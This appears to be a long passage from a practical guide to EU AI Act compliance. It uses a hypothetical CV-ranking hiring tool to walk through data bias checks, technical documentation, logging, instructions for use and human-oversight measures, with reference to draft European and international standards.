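The European Union deleted Article 10(5) in the Omnibus and moved its six conditions to Article 4a almost word for word. The old exception covered only providers of high-risk systems, while the new one also covers deployers of those systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. An employer that uses the hiring tool can therefore run its own check for bias against disabled applicants, if it meets the same conditions. Article 4a does not oblige these additional organisations to look for bias, but the provider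 of the hiring tool must do so under Article 10(2)(f).

The move also brought forward the exception's start date. According to a recital, the exception should apply from the Act's own date of application, 2 August 2026, so that providers can prepare. If it had stayed in Article 10, the hiring company could not have used it until its duties began.

The standards will give little help with the conditions in Article 10(5). Davenport explained in June 2025 that JTC 21 was not standardising the provision because it was a conditional permission rather than a requirement, and because the committee lacked precedents and expertise. He also questioned how anyone would standardise the term "strictly necessary".

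### The two draft standards and their international relatives

prEN 18284 deals with datasets. DIN gives its scope as requirements and guidance for creating and managing them, with metrics and methods for assessing representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. An outline that Davenport presented in 2025 follows a dataset from planning through raw data and labelling to release, maintenance and retirement. It also has a chapter on use, with emphasis on keeping test data independent in meaning from training data. Two differently worded versions of one person's CV, for example, should not end up on opposite sides of that divide.

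prEN 18283 deals with bias, whether it comes from data or from design choices in the algorithm. The 2025 outline covers how to assess bias, how to reduce it and how to limit its effects. Beside the clause on measures of bias, Davenport noted that help was welcome. The scope published by DIN includes bias that is "unwanted" by the provider and deployer according to their own specification of the system. A provider should not rely on that word. If the hiring company deliberately specified a preference for unbroken careers, the effect on women would be no accident of the model, but Article 10(2)(f) would still require the company to examine it.

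The bias draft is further along than prEN 18284. Comments on it closed on 24 November 2026, according to *Draft standards open for comments*, a list from the Dutch standards body NEN. JTC 21 had aimed to send both drafts to the Commission by 15 June, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), but prEN 18284 was not on NEN's list. The quality management standard took about five and a half months from the end of its enquiry to adoption, after 1,288 comments and a vote that fell short. At that pace, CEN and CENELEC would adopt the bias standard in May 2027, after the Commission's current request has expired.

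In the meantime, providers can buy finished international documents in the ISO/IEC 5259 series, which covers data quality for machine learning. Part 2 contains a quality model and measures, according to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-2* (2024), and Part 4 describes a process that includes labelling, according to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-4* (2024). Part 3 sets requirements for managing quality but defines no detailed process, methods or metrics, according to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-3* (2024). CEN and CENELEC have projects to adopt these parts unchanged, which would make them European standards, but not harmonised ones with a presumption of conformity.

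The closest document on bias is ISO/IEC TS 12791, which describes techniques for finding, reducing and monitoring unwanted bias over a system's life. Its table of contents (ISO/IEC, 2024) includes data sources, acceptance criteria and links with risk management. It covers classification and regression, meaning systems that sort cases into classes or predict a number. A tool that scores applicants and applies a cut-off does both. CEN and CENELEC have adopted the document, but *Standardised bias?* points out that it is a technical specification and not a standard.

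NTA 8047, a Dutch agreement from July 2026, is closer to a test procedure. It sets out methods for testing profiling algorithms for discrimination, according to Digital Government's *Technical agreement on testing profiling algorithm now available* (2026). It is voluntary and meant for government bodies, but a private company whose tool profiles applicants can also use the methods.

### Building on someone else's model

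Suppose the hiring company licensed a large language model and trained it further on 50,000 applications. It can fill in every row of the table of controls for those applications and for its test data, but almost none for the text the supplier originally used to train the model.

Under the Act, suppliers of general-purpose models must tell companies that build on them the type and origin of the training data and how they curated it. They must also publish a summary of the training content. A supplier whose model was on the market before August 2025 has until August 2027 to comply. The supplier must record its methods for detecting bias in the data in a separate file, which the AI Office and national authorities can request but customers can't. A company building a hiring tool on such a model may therefore learn that the training data include public web pages and licensed books, but not how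 often those pages describe engineers as men.

The European Union also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of any model inside it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply fully. The requirement exempts open-source tools but covers open general-purpose models. A company that downloads such a model from a public website may be unable to find anyone willing to sign the agreement.

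It is unsettled whether Article 10 covers the data used to train the original model. The Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, which, read literally, includes everything the model's supplier used for that purpose. A company that only writes instructions for a finished model could argue that it does no training, so only its test data is covered. But Article 10(1) applies to systems that "make use of techniques involving the training of AI models", without specifying who did the training. The natural place to settle this would be the Commission's guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, which it has not yet issued.

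Until then, the company can treat the original data as a gap under Article 10(2)(h). It records what it asked the supplier for and what it received, and tests the finished tool more thoroughly to compensate. These tests can show that the tool shortlists qualified women and men at similar rates in the jobs and countries tested, but not where the data came from, what share of the data is wrong, or how the model will behave on kinds of application that nobody tried. A recital of the Act also allows providers to use third parties that verify data governance as a certified service. If the supplier won't share its data, an independent firm could inspect the data and report to the company without handing them over.

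## Technical documentation and logging: Articles 11 and 12

By this stage the hiring company has checklist rows, a risk register, a register of data sources and a bias report for each model version. Article 11 requires the company to gather these and other records into a technical file before it sells the tool, and to keep the file up to date. Article 12 requires the tool to log its own operation automatically once it is ranking real applicants. An authority investigating a complaint will want both the file and the logs, because the logs help it check whether, on a particular day, the tool worked as the file describes.

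### Annex IV as a list of engineering records

The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists nine items that the technical documentation must contain at a minimum. A well-run software team already keeps most of them in some form.

| Annex IV item | Record at the hiring company | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1: general description, including purpose, version, hardware, user interface and instructions | Product description and manual | Product manager, with version numbers from the release system |
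| 2(a): development steps and use of third-party models or tools | Training configuration and component list | Version control |
| 2(b): design logic, key choices, assumptions and trade-offs | Design decision records | Developers |
| 2(c): architecture and computing resources | Architecture description and computing record | Developers and training system |
| 2(d): data | Data sheet for each dataset, covering origin, selection, labelling and cleaning | Source register and data pipeline |
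| 2(e): human oversight measures | Oversight assessment | Trials with recruiters |
| 2(f): changes planned in advance | Retraining plan | Head of development |
| 2(g): validation and testing | Test plan, test logs and signed reports | Test pipeline and head of testing |
| 2(h): cybersecurity measures | Security design and test results | Security team |
| 3: capabilities, limits, foreseeable unintended outcomes and control | Performance sheet, with accuracy for each group | Test pipeline and risk register |
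| 4: why the performance metrics are appropriate | Reasons for each metric | Checklist rows |
| 5: risk management system | Risk management file | Article 9 process |
| 6: changes over the system's life | Change log | Version control |
| 7: harmonised standards applied, or the solutions used instead | List of standards and completed checklist rows | Compliance manager |
| 8: EU declaration of conformity | Signed copy | Managing director |
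| 9: evaluation after sale | Post-market monitoring plan | Product manager |

Item 2(f) covers changes to the system that are planned in advance. A change planned in the initial conformity assessment does not count as a substantial modification, so a company that retrains its model every quarter should describe beforehand what data it will add, which inputs will stay fixed and which tests each new version must pass. A general statement that the model will be improved regularly is too vague to count as a plan.

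For item 4, the company can reuse its recorded reason for rejecting overall accuracy as a metric. Item 2(b) also requires the file to describe trade-offs, so it should explain why the company limits the gap in true positive rates but reports the gap in selection rates without limiting it.

A manufacturer whose product also falls under a law listed in Section A of Annex I writes a single file for both sets of rules. Under Article 18, every provider must keep its file available to the authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service.

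### Generating the file from version control and test pipelines

Version control software stores every past version of a set of files, with the date and author of each change. If the company keeps its documents under version control alongside its code, it can produce much of the technical documentation automatically.

1. Developers store the code, training configuration and written documents together. Datasets are usually too large for this, so the developers store a fingerprint of each one, a short code computed from a file that changes if the file changes.

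2. Each training run writes a record of the code version, configuration, data fingerprints and computing time, and of the fingerprint of the model it produced.

3. The test pipeline, a series of scripts that runs on every candidate version, loads the approved test plan and writes a report with results for each group.

4. The head of testing reads and signs the report. Annex IV asks for reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons", so an automatic "pass" is not enough.

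5. The release script collects the records under one release number and lists the changes since the previous release. It stops the release if a record is missing, or if someone has changed a component without updating the architecture description.

Keeping a separate file for each release mainly helps the company handle later complaints. If an applicant complains in 2029 about a ranking from 2028, the company needs the file for the version that ranked her, and can retrieve it by release number. If staff kept overwriting a single document, it would describe a later version of the tool.

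Scripts can check that a design decision record exists, but they can't supply the reasons for the decision or check that the recorded reasons are the real ones. A change log assembled from notes such as "fixed bug" is also of little use to an assessor. The company can require developers to state with every change why they made it and which row of the risk register it affects.

### The simplified form for smaller firms

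Small and medium-sized companies may provide the Annex IV information in a simplified way, and the Omnibus extended this option to small mid-caps. According to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, companies that choose this option must use a form that the Commission "shall establish", and notified bodies must accept that form.

The Commission does not appear to have published the form by early December 2026, and Article 11 sets no deadline for it. Small providers therefore cannot use the simplified route yet, and those preparing now should work from the full Annex IV. Little of that work is likely to be wasted, because the form will simplify how a company presents the annex's elements but still require all of them.

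The European Union also changed the rules on quality management, which previously let only microenterprises simplify parts of their quality management system. According to a recital of the Omnibus, all small and medium-sized companies should be able to do so. The recital does not mention small mid-caps, although the Commission's earlier list of planned guidelines, which EOC reposted, did. A hiring company with 600 staff can at least rely on Article 17(2), which makes the system proportionate to the provider's size without lowering the level of protection.

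### EN 18286 and the quality management system

The technical file describes one product, while the quality management system covers all the provider's high-risk products and governs how the provider produces each file. Article 17, as reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 17 Quality Management System* page, requires the provider to document the system in written policies, procedures and instructions, including a strategy for complying with the Act and procedures for managing changes.

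EN 18286, the only standard the Commission has cited for the Act, sets out such a system. iTeh Standards offers a free preview of the October 2025 draft, which may differ from the final text. The management clauses cover responsibilities, planning, staff competence and communication. The product development clauses cover the stages from first idea through design, verification and data management to product documentation. The operation clauses cover suppliers, changes, monitoring after sale, serious incidents and failures to meet requirements. Management then reviews how well the system works.

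One clause helps directly with item 7 of Annex IV. Under it, the provider selects a cited harmonised standard, a common specification, another standard, its own technical solution, or a combination of these for each requirement in Articles 9 to 15. With no other harmonised standard cited, the hiring company will mostly choose uncited standards or its own solutions, and it can copy these choices into the technical file.

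#### How it differs from ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001

In ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, quality includes meeting customer expectations. The draft of EN 18286 defines it only as meeting regulatory requirements. A hiring tool that passes over qualified women has a quality problem under EN 18286, even if it halves employers' reading time and none of them complain.

Besides focusing on risks to the organisation, ISO/IEC 42001 differs from the draft in letting a provider choose from a list of controls. Smith points out in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on the draft, that the ban on arbitrary choices in harmonised standards rules this out. Annexes in the draft match its clauses to both older standards, so a company certified to either can see which procedures it can reuse.

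AESIA's *Quality management system guideline* refers to the quality management draft as prEN 18228, which is the number of the risk management draft. A reader who relies on that number could buy the wrong document.

#### How much of Article 11 it covers

Only Annex ZA of the final standard settles how much of Article 11 the standard covers, and the free preview of the draft ends long before that annex. The table of contents suggests that coverage is limited, because "Product documentation" takes up less than a page, which is hardly enough to specify the contents of all nine items in Annex IV. The standard is more likely to support the first sentence of Article 11(1), on drawing up the technical documentation before sale and keeping it current, than the rules on what the documentation must contain. A provider that has not bought the final text should assume that it must justify the contents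 of its documentation itself.

### What Article 12 requires a system to record

High-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). A spreadsheet that a recruiter fills in after each session does not meet this requirement. The logs must make the system traceable to a degree that suits its intended purpose, and they must serve three aims.

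| Aim in Article 12(2) | Events that the hiring tool could record |
|---|---|
| Identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification | A new model version, a changed cut-off, a vacancy outside office work, a sudden fall in one group's scores |
| Support the provider's monitoring after sale | Scores, recruiters' overrides, results of the randomly picked low-ranked applications, CVs that the software could not read |
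| Let the deployer monitor operation | How far down the list recruiters read, warnings shown to them, outages |

The Act prescribes specific log fields for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare passers-by with a watchlist. The logs of these systems must include at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

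Other providers have to decide for themselves which fields to log. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding compliance gaps automatically, checks for a system identifier, time, input reference, output, operator, risk flags and a link to the system version. It calls these fields mandatory, which goes further than Article 12 for a hiring tool, but they are a sensible starting list. appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* guide adds changes made by users, and rules on who may read the logs.

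#### How long to keep the logs

Article 12 requires systems to be capable of logging, and Articles 19 and 26 require companies to keep the logs. Under Mishcon de Reya's text of *Article 19*, providers must keep the logs that are under their control for a period that suits the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) confirms from the amended Act that both duties start on the same dates as Article 12.

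If the hiring tool runs on the company's own servers, the company controls most of the logs. If an employer installs the tool on its own machines, the employer has to keep the logs. The contract should state who holds which logs and what happens to them when a subscription ends.

A six-month retention period will often be too short for hiring logs. In Germany, a rejected applicant generally has two months to assert a discrimination claim, but in France the limit is five years from the day the discrimination comes to light. And if the company needs a year of random picks to detect a gap between men and women, deleting logs after six months will remove records before the company knows it needs them.

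### One log entry from the hiring tool

Suppose the tool scores an application below the cut-off, and a recruiter reads it anyway because it is one of the ten picked at random for that vacancy.

| Field | Entry | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decision number | D-70192 | Which events belong to the same decision? |
| Time of scoring | 14 March 2028, 09:42:07 UTC | What else was happening, such as an outage or an update? |
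| Employer and vacancy | E-031, V-2217, office job | Was the employer using the tool for its intended purpose? |
| Model version | 4.2.1 | Had this version passed its release test? |
| Input reference | A-88213, with the file's fingerprint | Which application did the tool read, and has the file changed since? |
| Score | 0.58 | How did the tool rate the applicant? |
| Threshold | 0.61 | Why did the application land below the cut-off? |
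| Reason for display | Random pick | Why did a recruiter see a low-ranked application? |
| Reviewer | R-17 | Who checked it, and had that person received training? |
| Time of review | 15 March 2028, 14:20:31 UTC | Did the check happen before the employer rejected anyone? |
| Override | Moved to shortlist: tool misread foreign degree | Did the recruiter disagree with the tool, and why? |

The threshold needs its own field because it varies between vacancies. A score of 0.58 might put someone on the shortlist for one job but not for another, so nobody could reconstruct the outcome from the score alone.

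Scoring and review happen a day apart, so the tool should log them as separate events under one decision number. If it updated a single record, a recruiter's correction could overwrite the original result, and the company would lose the evidence of the tool's mistake.

The override field is the most useful one for improving the tool, but its data is also the easiest to make unreliable. If recruiters must type a long explanation every time, they will override less often or enter "other". A short list of reasons with room for a comment takes seconds to complete. If forty overrides cited foreign degrees, for example, that would justify a new row in the risk register.

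The draft logging standard's definition of an event includes an expected change that does not occur. A log of clicks would not show that recruiters never opened the random picks, so the tool should also record when a vacancy closes with random picks still unread.

### How prEN 18229-1 and ISO/IEC 24970 divide the work

iTeh Standards also previews the draft of ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on logging, which covers the technical side for any AI system. It groups the triggers for a log entry into normal operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. These include software errors, unusual inputs, attacks, signs of bias and model drift, a gradual change in how well a model fits its data. Further clauses separate required from recommended information and deal with storage and access. An annex gives an example of a data structure.

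prEN 18229-1, the European draft, connects logging to the AI Act. The preview in CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* shows clauses for each aim of Article 12, requirements for remote biometric identification, and an Annex ZA. A developer would use the international standard to design the log and the European one to decide which events the law makes relevant.

Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, attributes the split to the Vienna Agreement, under which ISO and CEN have avoided duplicating each other's work since 1991. The European logging draft, which is about 20 pages long, lists ISO/IEC 24970, EN 18286 and the risk management draft as normative references, so some or all of their content counts as requirements of the European standard. A company that wants to follow the logging draft may therefore need those three documents as well.

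The European draft's most useful addition is its definition of traceability for Article 12. A provider or authority must be able to reconstruct enough of the system's functioning from the logs to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The hiring company can test this by having someone outside the development team pick 60 logged decisions at random and try to establish the model version, the input, the type of job and the reason for the result in each case. If all 60 attempts succeed, the true failure rate is probably below 5%.

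The draft also has a table that sets extra requirements according to the kind of harm. If a harm is irreversible, the provider must keep the logs until people can identify the harm and trace its cause. Losing the chance of a particular job is arguably irreversible, even if the applicant later finds another. Under this requirement, many providers will have to keep logs for longer than the six-month minimum.

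Neither document was final in June 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 was at its last draft stage, and the European draft had entered enquiry on 28 May. If the European draft moves at the pace of EN 18286, CEN and CENELEC will adopt it in early February 2027, three weeks before the Commission's request expires, and the Commission will cite it in May. The catalogue of iTeh Standards, which sells the draft, lists a later publication date of 30 May 2027. The company should build its logs now and keep the list of recorded events easy to change. This is good practice anyway because, according to the introduction to the ISO draft, developers can't fully know what is worth logging until a system is running.

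### Complete logs and data protection

Every log field that makes a decision easier to reconstruct can also reveal personal information. The sample entry concerns an applicant and a recruiter, and both have rights over it. EU data protection law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. That law takes precedence over the retention rules in Articles 19 and 26, but the articles provide no guidance on balancing data protection against the need to reconstruct decisions.

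A log of every review also shows how fast recruiter R-17 works and how often R-17 disagrees with colleagues, which an employer could use to monitor staff. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that faced this problem. It added Langfuse, an open-source tool for tracing language-model applications, to its AI workflows, and could then diagnose errors that customers reported. Its logs identified only the customer organisation, not the individual user. Recording individuals would have required rebuilding the login and logging systems, and might have conflicted with privacy.

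The Act explicitly requires logs to identify reviewers only for remote biometric identification, so the employer can choose whether its hiring tool's logs do so. If the logs don't record reviewers at all, the employer can't tell whether one untrained recruiter or forty trained ones ignored the tool's warnings. Identifying each reviewer by a code such as R-17 is a reasonable compromise if only the employer holds the list matching codes to names and it agrees not to use the logs to assess performance.

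Several measures reduce the conflict over applicants' data:

- The log refers to the application instead of copying it. Staff who investigate a software error then see A-88213 and a score, and only a few people can open the CV.
- The company stores sex, age and any health data apart from the logs, and combines them only inside the bias test.
- The company deletes in stages. It might keep full entries for a year, then destroy the list that links codes to people, and keep only monthly totals after that.
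- The tool logs each time someone reads the logs.

A fingerprint can prove that a CV has not changed, but nobody can recover the CV from it. If the employer deletes applications after six months and the company keeps its logs for a year, the input references in the older half of the logs point to applications that no longer exist. The two deletion dates should match. Pseudonymised entries are still personal data for anyone who can link them back to a person, so replacing names with codes does not exempt the logs from data protection law.

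Applicants can ask to see their data, which can include log entries. In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the EU's Court of Justice held that people can learn when and why staff consulted their data, but not normally which employees did so. Applicants can also ask for deletion, but the company can refuse while the Act obliges it to keep the logs or while it needs them to defend a legal claim. After that, the possibility that the logs might be useful for research is unlikely to justify a refusal.

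The European draft standards offer limited help with log protection and privacy. In the contents list of prEN 18229-1, the two topics share a single heading that covers less than a page. The Commission has planned joint guidelines with the EU's data protection authorities on how the AI Act and data protection law fit together.

### When one decision has no single input

The sample entry is written for a tool in which one model reads one application and produces one score. Suppose the next version works in five steps instead.

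| Step | What happens | What the log needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tool receives a CV and a job description | References and fingerprints for both |
| 2 | A language model extracts the applicant's work history | Model version, settings, version of the written instructions, extracted text |
| 3 | The tool looks up the applicant's degree in a database | Search terms, database version, records returned |
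| 4 | A second language model compares the results with the job and gives a score | Everything the model received, and its output |
| 5 | A recruiter reviews the ranking | What the screen showed, the recruiter's decision and the reason |

If step 3 returns the wrong entry for a Brazilian degree, the final record contains a low score and a correct CV, with nothing to connect them. The error is visible only in the search result, so the record of each step needs the same decision number and a reference to the step that triggered it. Software developers call the resulting chain of records a trace.

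The log also has to contain the outputs of the intermediate steps. With an older ranking model, the company could rerun version 4.2.1 on the same application and expect the same score. But language models often generate text partly at random, and a supplier may update a model without changing its name, so a rerun may give a different answer. A model's written explanation of its score can't replace these records, because it may not reflect how the model reached the score.

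Longer chains are less likely to have complete records. If each step has a 99% chance of leaving a complete record, and gaps occur independently, 95% of five-step decisions will have a full trace, compared with 74% of 30-step decisions. The company should test for whole traces, because checking individual entries would show 99% in both cases.

*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) concludes that when several AI agents contribute to a decision, the evidence is scattered among the agents and no single log captures the whole decision. It proposes a common protocol for traces between agents, but leaves the formal specification to future work. The problem is worse when different companies run the agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that the companies have no shared mechanism for combining their evidence.

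Existing tools can collect much of the technical trace. *Traccia* (2026) builds on OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, and adds the model identifier, the session, fingerprints of inputs and outputs, and the reviewer's decision. It presents this as a way to gather compliance data without developers writing extra code for it. That is plausible for steps 1 to 4, but at step 5 someone still has to decide which reasons a recruiter can choose from and what the screen should show.

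A full technical trace may also miss problems in how people and the software interacted. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are therefore insufficient, using a hypothetical hiring process as an example. Its proposed log would also record when authority passes between person and system, when someone exercises oversight, how misunderstandings are corrected, and who is responsible for the final decision.

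This reads a good deal into Article 12, which mentions none of these events. Recording every misunderstanding would also mean watching recruiters much more closely. But the proposed field for who made the final decision is worth adding to the hiring tool, and the company should also log what that person had seen by then. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) explains why a bare log can satisfy part of the recording duty and still be poor evidence of oversight. An entry showing that R-17 approved a ranking at 14:20 proves that R-17 clicked a button, but an authority also needs to know whether the screen showed the failed degree lookup.

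The supplier of the language model may hold some of the records, outside the company's control. The company can log what it sends and receives, but not an unannounced change to the model. It can use the written agreement that the Act requires between them to secure a fixed model version, or at least notice before each update.

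## Information for deployers and human oversight: Articles 13 and 14

The logs can't show whether recruiter R-17 knew the tool's weaknesses or could easily have overruled a ranking. Articles 13 and 14 address both questions through the information deployers receive and the control people have over the running system. The Omnibus changed neither article.

### Writing the instructions for use

The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists what the instructions must contain. Suppose the retrained hiring tool has passed its tests on fresh applications, shortlisting 74% of 400 qualified men and 71% of 400 qualified women. Its instructions might include these entries.

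| Item in Article 13(3) | Entry for the hiring tool |
|---|---|
| (a) Provider | Name, address and a contact whose messages staff read every working day |
| (b)(i) Intended purpose | Ranks applications for office jobs, for recruiters who make the decision themselves. Not for manual, medical or apprenticeship vacancies. |
| (b)(ii) Declared performance | Shortlists 74% of qualified men and 71% of qualified women, tested on complete CVs sent to German employers |
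| (b)(ii) and (iii) Known failure conditions | Misreads some foreign degrees. Less accurate on scanned CVs. |
| (b)(iv) Ability to explain output | Shows the three passages of the CV that changed the score most |
| (b)(v) Results for specific groups | Rates by sex and age. No test yet for disabled applicants. |
| (b)(vi) Input requirements | CVs as text files in German or English, and a job description of at least 100 words |
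| (b)(vii) Interpreting the output | A score orders the applicants for one vacancy. It is not the probability that someone will do the job well. |
| (c) Planned changes | Retraining every quarter with the same inputs and the same release tests |
| (d) Oversight measures | Recruiters also read ten random applications from below the cut-off, at about three minutes each. |
| (e) Resources and maintenance | Current web browser, support until 2032, monthly check of unreadable CVs |
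| (f) Logs | How to export, store and read them |

Providers need to take the most care when declaring performance, because the Act requires them to state the level of accuracy "which can be expected". An employer whose applicants upload photographs of their CVs should expect worse results than the provider measured, so the provider should state the test conditions beside the accuracy figure.

The information must be "concise, complete, correct and clear", and it is hard to be both concise and complete. The company could write one page for recruiters, covering the tool's purpose, exclusions, failure conditions and how to override a ranking, and a longer manual for the employer's technical and compliance staff. To test whether the page is clear, it could give it to 20 recruiters who have never used the tool and ask them what a score of 0.58 means. If six of them answer that the applicant has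 a 58% chance of succeeding in the job, the company should rewrite the page, even though every statement on it is correct.

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use, so each instruction becomes a duty for the provider's customers. A provider could easily instruct deployers of a ranking tool to read every application in full, but that would defeat the purpose of buying the tool.

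### Telling the public is a separate duty

Article 13 covers the information a provider must give the deployer, while Article 50 covers what people must be told when they deal with an AI system, whether or not it is high-risk. *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article from the German electrical engineering association VDE, explains that people must generally be told when they are interacting directly with AI, unless this is obvious. The Article 50 duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations*.

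A tool that ranks CVs in the background does not interact with applicants, so this part of Article 50 does not apply to it. If the company added a chatbot that interviewed applicants, the chatbot would have to tell them that it is an AI. That notice would not help satisfy Article 13, because it gives the employer no information about accuracy or limits.

Article 26(11) requires the employer to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. Article 86 gives a person whom such a decision significantly affects the right to ask the employer to explain the system's role in it. The employer can do so only if the provider has given it the necessary information.

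### What "interpret the output" demands

Under the recital behind Article 13, as published on the Future of Life Institute's website, deployers should be able to understand how the system works, evaluate its functionality, and understand its strengths and limitations. A recruiter can interpret a ranking appropriately if she knows what the score measures, how large a difference between scores must be to be meaningful, and which kinds of application the tool handles badly, so the provider does not have to disclose the inner workings of its model to every recruiter.

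The Act does not require every provider to add an explanation method, because point (b)(iv) covers technical capabilities to explain the output only "where applicable". For a complex model, though, some explanation is the obvious way to meet several duties at once. AAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* links explanation techniques to Article 13(1) and to three items in the instructions for use.

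Two kinds of explanation are common. Attribution shows which parts of the input raised or lowered the score. A counterfactual describes a small change that would have altered the result, such as "with two more years of bookkeeping, this applicant would have made the shortlist". AESIA's guide to human oversight (2025) recommends counterfactuals and wording adapted to each type of user. ISO/IEC TS 6254, a published international specification, covers approaches to explainability. BSI, the British standards body, presents it as a practical framework for explaining decisions to the people they affect.

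#### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Experiments give less reason for confidence than the guides do. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 clinicians on diagnosing patients from short case descriptions. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also showed an image highlighting what had influenced it, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops was small enough to be due to chance. The highlighted areas were sometimes plainly irrelevant to the diagnosis, but many clinicians still followed the advice.

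In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. Written explanations from language models can have a similar effect. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues report that longer explanations made users more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate.

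*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence in favour. In its five studies, 731 people solved mazes with AI help, and explanations reduced over-reliance when they made it much easier to check the answer than to work it out alone. That is probably the right rule for the hiring tool too. A recruiter can't check "Low match with job profile", but she can see within seconds that "Degree not recognised: Universidade de São Paulo" is a bad reason to mark a candidate down.

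The explanation also has to match how the model produced the score. The company can test this by deleting the highlighted passage from a CV and scoring the CV again. If the score hardly changes, the passage was not the reason for the original score.

### The five abilities in Article 14(4)

The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five things that the people overseeing a system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

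| Ability | Measure for the hiring tool | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand capacities and limits, and monitor operation | A warning appears when a vacancy differs from the tested job types. A weekly panel shows unreadable CVs and unusual scores. | Recruiters sort ten sample vacancies into suitable and unsuitable. |
| (b) Stay aware of over-reliance | Recruiters record their own view of each random pick before its score appears. | Test with planted errors |
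| (c) Interpret the output | The screen shows the passages behind a score and marks close scores as ties. | Recruiters explain five results in their own words. |
| (d) Not use, disregard, override or reverse the output | A recruiter can switch to an unsorted list or move an applicant with one click. Rejection emails wait two working days. | Testers reverse a rejection before the email leaves. |
| (e) Intervene or stop | A button halts ranking for one vacancy or for all. | Practice drill every six months |

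Delaying the rejection emails lets the recruiter reverse a rejection before the applicant acts on it. If the emails go out as soon as the ranking is complete, the recruiter can still change the record, but the applicant may already have taken another job.

Stopping the system needs similar thought, because the Act requires it to halt "in a safe state". For an insulin pump, that state may be hard to define, since giving no insulin is also dangerous. For the hiring tool, it is fairly simple: applications appear in the order they arrived, and nobody is rejected automatically.

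Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe point (b) is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The bias is automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's suggestions more than they deserve. The provider must enable people to "remain aware" of it, but it arises at the deployer, where workload, motivation and office routine contribute. A pop-up reminder might therefore satisfy the wording of the provision without reducing the bias.

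Making recruiters commit to a view before they see the score is a stronger measure. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs of this sort on 199 people. The designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but people liked them least. The company should expect customer complaints and some pressure to make the step optional.

Article 14 does not require a person to approve every output. AESIA distinguishes a human "in the loop", who validates each action before it takes effect, from one "on the loop", who can reverse it afterwards, and usually recommends a human in the loop for high-risk systems. Even when recruiters make every hiring decision, they never see most of the applications below the system's cut-off, so no human is in the loop for those applicants.

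### Two people for each biometric match

Deployers of remote biometric identification systems also may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, and authorities in these areas are among the most likely users of such systems.

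Under a recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the two people who make the checks can come from the same organisation or different ones, and one of them can be the system's operator. It may be enough for the system to record both checks automatically in its logs.

The two reviewers must check each match "separately", which affects how many errors they catch. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 4%. If the second reviewer sees the first one's verdict and copies it, the figure stays at 20%. In practice it will fall between the two even when the reviewers work apart, because the same lookalike tends to fool both. The system should therefore hide each reviewer's verdict from the other until both have answered.

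The competence of human reviewers matters as much as their number. White and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, had people search lists of candidate faces selected by passport software. Students made errors in over half of cases with adult faces, and passport officers who used the software daily did no better. Specially trained facial examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate than both groups.

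AESIA's guide could mislead a provider about when the rule applies. It uses "identification" for a search of a comprehensive database and "recognition" for a search of a limited, preselected set, but the Act's definition of biometric identification sets no minimum database size. A stadium that checked visitors' faces against a list of 40 banned fans would be identifying people. Confirming that someone is who they claim to be, as when a phone unlocks, is verification and falls outside the rule.

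### The draft standards and their international relatives

AESIA's guide and VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (February 2026) cite prEN 18229-1 for human oversight. Both predate the renumbering of the drafts, and human oversight is now covered in prEN 18229-3.

According to the CEN table of contents, that draft has the provider identify risk scenarios, work out how quickly a person would have to react, and choose oversight measures to fit. The measures fall into three categories, which are reviewing results afterwards, intervening after an alert, and monitoring continuously. The hiring tool mostly needs the first, since hours or days pass between a ranking and a rejection. One clause covers cases in which no human could react in time, and another covers overload, which is a real possibility for a recruiter with 40 open vacancies.

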